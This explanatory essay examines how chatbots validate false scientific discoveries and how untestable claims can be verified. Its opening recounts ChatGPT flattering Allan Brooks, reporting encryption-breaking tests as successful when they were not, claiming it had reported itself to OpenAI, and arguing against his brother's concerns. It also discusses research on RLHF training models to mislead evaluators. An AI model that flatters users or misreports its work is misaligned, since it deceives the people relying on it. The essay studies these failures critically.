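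The conversation began with a question about pi. Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". They then developed "chronoarithmics", a theory in which numbers change over time. Eight hours after the first question, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

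Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time. In one of these exchanges, a week into the conversation, he asked whether the theory existed only inside a role-play, and ChatGPT replied that he was "deep in the woods of something real" (Milton, 2026, *Man vs. Machine*).

Brooks also asked for proof. ChatGPT wrote real programs to break standard encryption, and when these made little progress, it reported success anyway. Brooks had no training in computer science and couldn't tell that the report was false. The newspaper showed the material to Terence Tao, who found that it confused the technical meanings of terms with their informal ones. Tao added that a model asked for code to verify something will often "just cheat".

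At ChatGPT's urging, Brooks warned security agencies and researchers that their encryption was broken. Almost nobody replied, which ChatGPT attributed to the seriousness of his findings. When his brother suspected mania, ChatGPT gave reasons why the brother was wrong. Several friends who had seen screenshots of the conversation came to share his belief.

Brooks consulted a second chatbot, Google's Gemini, twice. The first time, according to Milton, it replied that if the theory was viable, his mind was "almost unprecedented in human history". On 24 May he opened a new chat and asked more neutrally, as a hypothetical, how likely such a framework was to be wrong. Gemini rated the chance of a real discovery as "approaching 0%". Brooks spent half an hour passing each chatbot's replies to the other, until ChatGPT conceded that the results were not real.

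ChatGPT's confession was no better as evidence than its reassurances, because Brooks had stopped believing in the theory and ChatGPT was again agreeing with him. It also told him that it had reported itself to OpenAI's staff, which it had no means of doing. Gemini's verdict was correct, but Brooks had only described the theory and what it could supposedly do, so the verdict probably reflected how rarely such claims are true. Gemini might have given the same odds to a real breakthrough by an amateur.

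### How agreement passes for evidence

Chatbots generate likely continuations of a conversation, so once the conversation treats a theory as a breakthrough, the next reply probably will too. That reply makes the user more confident, and a more confident prompt makes further agreement more likely. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány and colleagues attribute such loops to an interaction between chatbots' tendencies and people's own biases. In their simulations, the two sides amplify each other, which shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

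Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, ran the company's classifiers on a conversation of more than 200 messages between Brooks and ChatGPT. Milton reports that ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86% of its messages, and in 91% it flattered him as unique.

A model's reassurance is no evidence for a theory if the model would give it whether or not the theory were true, but people can easily give each reassurance a little weight. If Brooks had treated each one as independent evidence favoring the theory by only 6 to 5, fifty of them would have multiplied the odds by 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. But they all came from one model continuing one story, so they were closer to a single answer repeated 50 times. The experts' silence was no evidence either, because busy people ignore most messages of this kind whether or not the claims are true.

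Brooks was unusual in asking so often. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,200 conversations with Claude that had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's view of reality. The most common cause was Claude endorsing what the user already believed, and Claude rarely made things up. Most users sought validation and built on it, and few tested their beliefs against anything else.

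### How common are such cases?

Nobody has measured how many people come to believe in a false discovery, but three studies give partial information.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Nine of the logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. These numbers describe harmful cases but don't measure how common they are, since many participants came from a support group for people with such experiences.

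Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025. They found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of adopting a distorted belief. They consider the second figure a lower bound because people can act on a false belief without mentioning it to the chatbot. The first figure could be too high because another Claude model classified the conversations. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Both figures also include beliefs about surveillance, relationships and religion. Conversations about science and technology had lower rates of these problems than personal ones.

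OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. It is unclear whether Brooks would have been among them. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of his chats saw signs of a manic episode, while his own therapist did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional. Someone can also believe a false theorem without being ill, as researchers who later withdraw their papers do.

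### Does training on approval make errors more convincing?

Human raters can reward only what looks right to them, so training a model on their ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), might teach it to look right more often without being right more often. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the main experiment, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

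After the model was trained, evaluators approved its answers more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of incorrect answers they approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward imitated human judgments on this task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when it imitated general chatbot ratings. If half the answers are correct and evaluators accept 80% of the correct ones, the first increase would lower the share of approved answers that are correct from 66% to 55%.

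In a third experiment, on programming, the false-positive rate rose by 18.3 percentage points. The model there was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, not for winning human approval. Wen and colleagues chose those tests because their evaluators tended to write similarly simple ones.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the original code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the result, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments, reran it and found no support for the original claim. The size of the reported increases is no longer credible, although one failed replication doesn't show that the effect is absent.

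Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general point that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Sharma and colleagues found some evidence of that incentive in real use, where users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least a moderate potential for distortion. They also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training in place of human raters. It sometimes scored the more distorting answer higher, even though its developers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers.

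In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after users complained that it flattered them excessively. Brooks asked his question about pi roughly a week later, so withdrawing the update did not solve the problem.

### When experts judge ideas

Specialists can also overrate an idea before anyone has tried it. For the 2024 paper *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had 49 language-processing researchers write project proposals and an AI system write others on the same topics. Another step had 79 researchers review the proposals without knowing their origin. On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers rated the AI's ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the human ones 4.84.

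In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned AI or human proposals. Each spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures: novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's lead disappeared, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

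Reviewers can judge only how promising a proposal sounds until a finished paper shows whether the method worked. The first set of scores therefore partly measured how well the AI system wrote proposals. Kong and colleagues likewise list ideas that weaken once someone implements them among the recurring problems of AI research systems. The experiment covered one field, and its models were from 2024, so the gap may be smaller now. Finding the gap took more than 4,300 hours of skilled work on 43 ideas, which is why most ideas never get such a test.

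### Tests a user can apply

Starting a fresh session is the correction with the most evidence. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 excerpts from the conversations of 18 harmed users and had newer models write the next reply after each excerpt. Delusional replies included those that endorsed an implausible belief or claimed abilities the model lacked. For GPT-5.4, every additional 100 messages of earlier conversation raised the share of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points.

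Switching to another model does not help much if the user gives it the earlier conversation. The New York Times gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from Brooks's conversation. Both continued much as ChatGPT had, regardless of where in the conversation they started. A new chat may also carry over some history, because ChatGPT recalls details from earlier chats by default. A user who wants an independent answer has to turn that feature off.

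The choice of model matters too, though a newer or larger one is not always better. On the *DelusionEval* excerpts, 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies were delusional, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o and 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model tested showed at least some of the harmful behaviors. These percentages do not apply to ordinary conversations because the excerpts were chosen for being harmful, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

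There is much less evidence that neutral wording helps. It comes mainly from two questions Brooks asked Gemini, which praised the theory when the question was leading and dismissed it when the question was neutral. The two chats also differed in other ways, and a model can give different answers even to the same question.

If a model tends to agree with its user, a hostile prompt such as "find the fatal error in this proof" may lead it to report an error that doesn't exist. The prompt is still useful if the reply points to a specific line that someone can check. A user can also present the claim in two fresh sessions, once as a believer and once as a skeptic. If the verdict changes with the user's attitude, neither answer is strong evidence. Researchers have not tested this method on people like Brooks.

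A prediction fixed in advance is harder to explain away. To test whether Brooks's method could break encryption, a friend could have encrypted a random string of 20 digits and asked him to recover it. A useless method would have a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of succeeding, however convincing its explanation. The one expert who answered Brooks did something similar by sending him puzzles to crack. The friend would have to choose the string and compare the answer without using the chatbot, since ChatGPT had already reported successful tests that never happened. This check needs no psychological study to support it, but it works only for claims that predict something a person can observe soon.

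Outside experts have ended such beliefs by examining the work itself. Milton describes Joe Alary, whose chatbot had convinced him that he was close to a unified theory of physics. He spent more than $25,000 on equipment and eventually hired programmers to build on his work. They found only meaningless blocks of code, because he had been saving over the same file every day. Tao could also see what was wrong with Brooks's formulas, while friends who had only screenshots of the conversation found it persuasive. Experts do make mistakes in refereeing proofs and rating untested ideas, so their approval is weaker evidence than a passed test. But outsiders have a harder problem, which is getting an expert to look at their work at all.

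### The burden on institutions

Brooks wrote to dozens of researchers about just one of his claims, a supposed message from aliens, and none replied. An expert who answered everyone who sent such claims would have little time for anything else. Ignoring them all is reasonable when nearly all are wrong, but then the rare correct claim from an unknown person is ignored too.

The same pressure has reached arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. Its announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) limited each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October and called the limit a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported in November that submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October.

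The cap does restrict mass production, since one submitter would need more than four years to post the 100 papers that one AI system wrote in 228 hours. But the cap applies equally to correct and incorrect papers, so it raises the share of correct ones only if authors hold back their weakest work. It also would not stop someone like Brooks, with a single mistaken discovery to announce.

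## What can be done when the claim cannot be tested?

A friend could have tested Allan Brooks's claim about encryption in an afternoon, with a string of 20 digits. Many scientific claims cannot be tested so easily. The organizers of a NeurIPS workshop on verification describe the truth about them as "expensive, delayed, incomplete, or unavailable". More money would solve only some of these problems.

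| Why there is no test | Example of a claim | Would more resources help? |
|---|---|---|
| The system has no access to the world | A chatbot proposes that a new protein binds to a virus | Yes, a laboratory can measure it within weeks |
| The test is too slow or costly | A theory describes how gravity behaves at the smallest scales | Often, but sometimes only in principle |
| The test would do harm | A certain dose of lead lowers children's intelligence by five points | No, though they can pay for studies of accidental exposure |
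| The event is unique | Europe would have avoided war in 1914 if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived | No, though archives may hold more evidence |
| Rival theories predict the same data | Moving objects shrink because they travel through an invisible medium | No |

VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists a candidate framework for combining gravity with quantum mechanics among the results that AI systems helped produce in ten days of November. Quantum effects of gravity should become strong at energies around 10¹⁵ times those of the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator. With present technology, no one could build a collider that reaches those energies, whatever the budget. Physicists can look for faint effects at lower energies, but a theory need not predict any that their instruments could detect.

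### Two theories, one set of data

Philosophers call it *underdetermination* when the evidence fits more than one theory. The claim about shrinking objects comes from a real case. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley sent light back and forth along two perpendicular paths of length L and compared the travel times. Physicists then believed that light moved through a medium called the ether. If the apparatus moves through the ether at speed v in the direction of one path, and light travels at speed c, the round trips should take

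(2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²) along that path, and

(2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²) along the other.

The experiment did not show the expected difference. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Hendrik Lorentz kept the idea of the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shorten in the direction of travel. If the first path shrinks by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), the two times are equal. At the speed of the Earth's orbit, the path shrinks by about five parts in a billion.

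Albert Einstein's special relativity of 1905 does without an ether. Lorentz's finished theory keeps the ether but uses the same equations for lengths and times, so the two theories agree on every measurement of these quantities. By Bayes' rule, a result that is equally probable under both theories does not change the odds between them, however often physicists repeat the experiment. Physicists prefer Einstein's theory for good reasons that are not measurements. It does not require an undetectable medium, and it led to general relativity, his theory of gravity.

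Other ties between explanations are temporary. Newton's law of gravity did not quite account for Mercury's orbit, and *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) describes how astronomers explained the discrepancy with an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. This explanation fit the orbit, but it also implied that there was a planet to find, so a better search that found nothing could count against it.

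### What reasoning alone can settle

Reasoning can expose a contradiction without new data. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks an AI system could have noticed that the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism conflicts with Newton's idea of absolute time. A contradiction proves that at least one assumption is false, but it doesn't show which one or what should replace it.

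*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) examines another case in detail, the physics of hot objects. Classical physics gives every possible light wave inside a hot oven the same average energy. The number of possible waves grows with the square of the frequency ν, without limit, so the total energy is infinite. In 1900 Max Planck avoided this by assuming that matter exchanges energy with light only in units of E = hν, where h is a constant. At high frequencies one unit is more energy than the heat can usually supply, so those waves hold almost no energy and the total is finite. The infinite total implied that the classical assumptions could not all be true, but logic did not lead from there to hν.

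Derivations can also be checked for errors. In 1913 Einstein's collaborator Marcel Grossmann found something close to the correct equations for general relativity. He and Einstein dropped them because Grossmann wrongly concluded that they did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. The mistake came from an assumption about unchanging gravitational fields, and it delayed them by about two years. Zahavy believes that current systems could in principle find such a mistake.

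Reasoning can also reveal a consequence that nobody has noticed. In November 1915 Einstein calculated that his new equations gave Mercury the orbit that astronomers had observed decades earlier. He needed no new observations, but the calculation could not have confirmed his equations without the old ones.

When two accounts are both consistent and both fit the data, an AI system can still offer an opinion about which is better. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) suggests that such opinions may be unreliable. A model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing theory, in three historical disputes and two invented ones. It was right 87% of the time with the real names in place and 48% of the time with every name disguised, where guessing would score 50%. Relativity was the exception, at 100% either way, because the model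 could recognize the factor √(1 − v²/c²). This model relied mostly on recall of which explanation had won, though five disputes are a small sample and larger models may do better.

### Does a system need a body?

Zahavy's main argument is about where hypotheses come from. He distinguishes *induction*, which generalizes from examples, and *deduction*, which works out consequences, from *abduction*, which invents an explanation for something surprising. Einstein began working toward general relativity by imagining an observer in a falling elevator. Induction could not have replaced this thought experiment, because Newton's law already fit nearly all the data. Zahavy argues that the thought experiment worked because Einstein could simulate the experience and connect it to his equations, while a language model handles the words without the sensations that give them meaning. He therefore recommends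 giving AI systems physically consistent simulated worlds in which they can act.

Balani and Panda reply that Planck's idea came from a mathematical contradiction and involved no bodily experience. They may overstate how little the data contributed. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, Planck already had a formula that matched the experiments fairly well and went looking for the reason, which also required no bodily experience. Balani and Panda also relay Zheng-Xin's objection that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations from special relativity and quantum field theory, largely by deduction. They still doubt that today's models can make such leaps, because being wrong has no consequences for a running model.

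Another reply is that people have already connected symbols to the world. Farmer (2026) argues in *Abduction Without a Body* that scientific diagrams and notation contain enough structure to make some discoveries possible, whether the reader is a person or a machine. In Farmer's example, Claude Fable 5 received a figure about the lasting effects of gravitational waves and an instruction to search for similar-looking images. It found the same drawing convention in maps of how gravity distorts the light of distant galaxies, and proposed that the mathematics behind the two was equivalent. A person supplied the search strategy, however, and nobody independent has repeated the checks. Farmer also concedes that the method may not extend to forming hypotheses about causes or designing experiments.

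Verification depends much less on where a hypothesis came from than on whether it is later checked against observations. Claude has no body, but a laboratory sensor measured whether its proteins bound. Recorded data can also provide a check, as data on Mercury's orbit did for Einstein's general relativity. However, a system confined to records cannot intervene, for instance by blocking a gene to see whether an effect disappears. Having a body would not have helped anyone choose by experiment between Lorentz's theory and Einstein's special relativity.

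A claim's distance from the training data doesn't show whether it is true either. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that the statements a model has never seen include both discoveries and falsehoods. In its experiments on two model families, models made more discoveries when their training data contained more facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala's bound implies that such data also makes a calibrated model fabricate more.

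### Checking parts and repeating derivations

An untestable claim usually has parts that can be checked. A new theory of gravity, for example, must be free of contradictions and agree with Newton's law where gravity is weak. Failing such a check counts heavily against a theory, but passing is weaker evidence in its favor because rival theories may pass too. A mistaken check can also lead researchers to reject a good theory, as Grossmann's did.

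The method assumes that the parts cover everything the claim depends on, including the step that joins them. That step is often the weakest, as it was in the reports by the AI system Kosmos.

A second derivation guards against slips in the first. Feynman's route to Einstein's equations is valuable because it starts from different assumptions, so the two routes are unlikely to contain the same algebraic error. It would be stronger evidence if Feynman hadn't known the result in advance. Two derivations from the same premises show only that the conclusion follows from them. The method also assumes that the two derivers don't make the same mistakes, and language models often do. Farmer proposes giving a second model the hypothesis without the first model's reasoning. This prevents the second model from copying an error, but it can still make the same error independently.

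### Debate between models

In a *debate*, two models defend opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Akbir Khan and colleagues tried this in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

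That is a large gain, but the debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. The judges therefore had some text they knew was accurate, and no such text exists for an untestable claim. In the benchmark *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, where agents also argued over claims, the arguments did little to separate true claims from false ones.

Debate relies on a decisive point, such as a contradiction or a bad derivation, and on a judge who will recognize it. Two models, one arguing for Lorentz and the other for Einstein, could go on indefinitely without either getting a prediction wrong.

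### Predicting results held back from the system

Researchers can also withhold a known result from a system and see whether it predicts that result. Google's AI co-scientist was tested this way on José Penadés's unpublished finding about bacteria. A correct prediction is weak evidence if rival theories predict the same result.

The method assumes that a system which predicts well has found the right explanation, and there is evidence against that. Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets that obeyed Newton's law. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa distinguishes good predictions from a model of the world that explains them, and asks whether AI has progressed from the first to the second. This model had not, since 张 reports that it produced a different law of gravity for each planetary system, all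 of them wrong. Someone who tested it only on held-back orbits might have missed this.

The result also has to stay hidden from the model. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns landmark discoveries into puzzles without the field's usual terms, so that a model can't just recall the answer. This helps less when the mathematics itself is famous, like the factor in relativity. Farmer plans a test on thirty scientific figures, some of them decoys that look related to another field but aren't. The correct matches stay secret until every model has finished, and a false match is penalized more than a missed one. Farmer has reported no results yet.

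### Models that stop at a date

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a more ambitious version of the same idea. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it did, he would consider it artificial general intelligence.

Developers have to train a new model on old text, because telling a current model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later years (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. It still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can get into the training data through misdated documents or modern introductions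 to old books.

Transcribing old print causes further problems. With the same amount of computation, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts. Levine and colleagues also used present-day Claude models to teach talkie to hold a conversation, and they acknowledge that this shaped its behavior.

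*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by asking models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after a model's training cutoff suggests a leak. A wrong answer is weaker evidence against one, since the model may have read about the event without being able to recall it.

Early attempts at rediscovery have mostly failed. Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that had led to quantum theory, along with Einstein's elevator thought experiment. According to 张, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, close to the idea of photons, but it could not build on this. These failures are weak evidence about stronger systems. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which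 is far behind today's best.

Hassabis's 1911 cutoff creates another difficulty, because Einstein had already published the principle behind the elevator thought experiment, that acceleration mimics gravity, in 1907. A model trained on text up to 1911 could have read about the leap that Zahavy says it can't make. Much of what remained was mathematical work that Zahavy considers plausible for a language model, so passing the test would not refute him.

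A pass also would not show that the model could recognize its own discovery. Suppose it wrote a thousand theories of gravity, one of which was general relativity. A grader today would spot the right one immediately, but a physicist in 1911 could not have. To test the model's judgment, graders would have to count the wrong theories it rated as highly as the right one. Even then, they would be assuming that success with a past discovery carries over to open questions.

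### Track records

Someone who can't test a claim can check how often the same system's similar claims turned out to be right. A short record gives only a rough estimate. If 18 of 20 earlier claims held up, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 68% to 99%.

The larger assumption is that the new claim resembles those already tested. Most of Claude's protein designs for one target bound to it, but none of its designs for another target did, and the prediction scores had shown almost no sign of this beforehand. Tested claims also tend to be the ones that were easy to test, so a good record in measuring particle masses, for example, would be a doubtful guide to whether claims about quantum gravity are right.

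A claim that cannot be tested today may become testable later. Much of the evidence for general relativity, for example, arrived after Einstein published it. If developers publish a system's predictions with a date and a stated probability, later readers can score them and add the results to the system's track record. Claims that no observation could ever decide cannot be scored this way.

### When unchecked claims become training data

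An unchecked claim can do more damage if the system then learns from it. Avestimehr and colleagues analyze this in *NOVA*, using a simplified model of retraining that leaves out most of what happens inside a neural network. The system stores the outputs it accepts, and each round of retraining makes stored items more likely. Let Qₜ(x) be the probability of generating x in round t. For a stored item i and a true result k that the system has not yet found,

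Qₜ(k) / Qₜ(i) ≤ (Q₀(k) / Q₀(i)) · e^(−ηΔt)

where η is the strength of the retraining and Δ is the least advantage in score that i has over k in any round. The ratio shrinks exponentially, so early accepted items crowd out the rest.

Suppose each candidate starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being k, and the system generates 100 candidates per round. If that chance stayed the same, the system would almost certainly generate k within 1,000 rounds. If the chance halves after every round, the expected number of times k appears is 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.0025 and so on, which never exceeds 0.02, so the system has at most a 2% chance of ever generating k.

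Avestimehr and colleagues show that *anchoring* prevents this. Each retraining step also pulls the system back toward a fixed *base distribution* B, for example by replaying the original training data. If the system starts at B, every item's probability stays within these limits:

e^(−ηL/λ) · B(x) ≤ Qₜ(x) ≤ e^(ηL/λ) · B(x)

Here λ is the strength of the pull and L is the largest difference in score between any two items. With η = 0.69, L = 1 and λ = 0.5, no probability falls below a quarter of its starting value or rises above four times it. The chance of generating k then stays at least 1 in 40,000, and 1,000 rounds produce it at least 92% of the time.

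Anchoring does not remove false claims from the store, because its pull depends on how probable a claim is under B and not on whether it is true. In this example, a false claim can still become up to four times as likely as it was at the start, and B may already give it a high probability if it is a common misconception. Anchoring also can't help the system find an idea to which B gives no probability.

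A verifier is meant to keep errors out of the store of accepted claims, and the false-positive rate a system can tolerate falls as new discoveries become rarer. It is safer to leave a claim that nobody can test out of the rewards and the training data, or at least to label it as untested. If a system had accepted Lorentz's ether theory in 1904 and kept retraining on its own approved output without an anchor, it would have become less likely with every round to propose Einstein's alternative.
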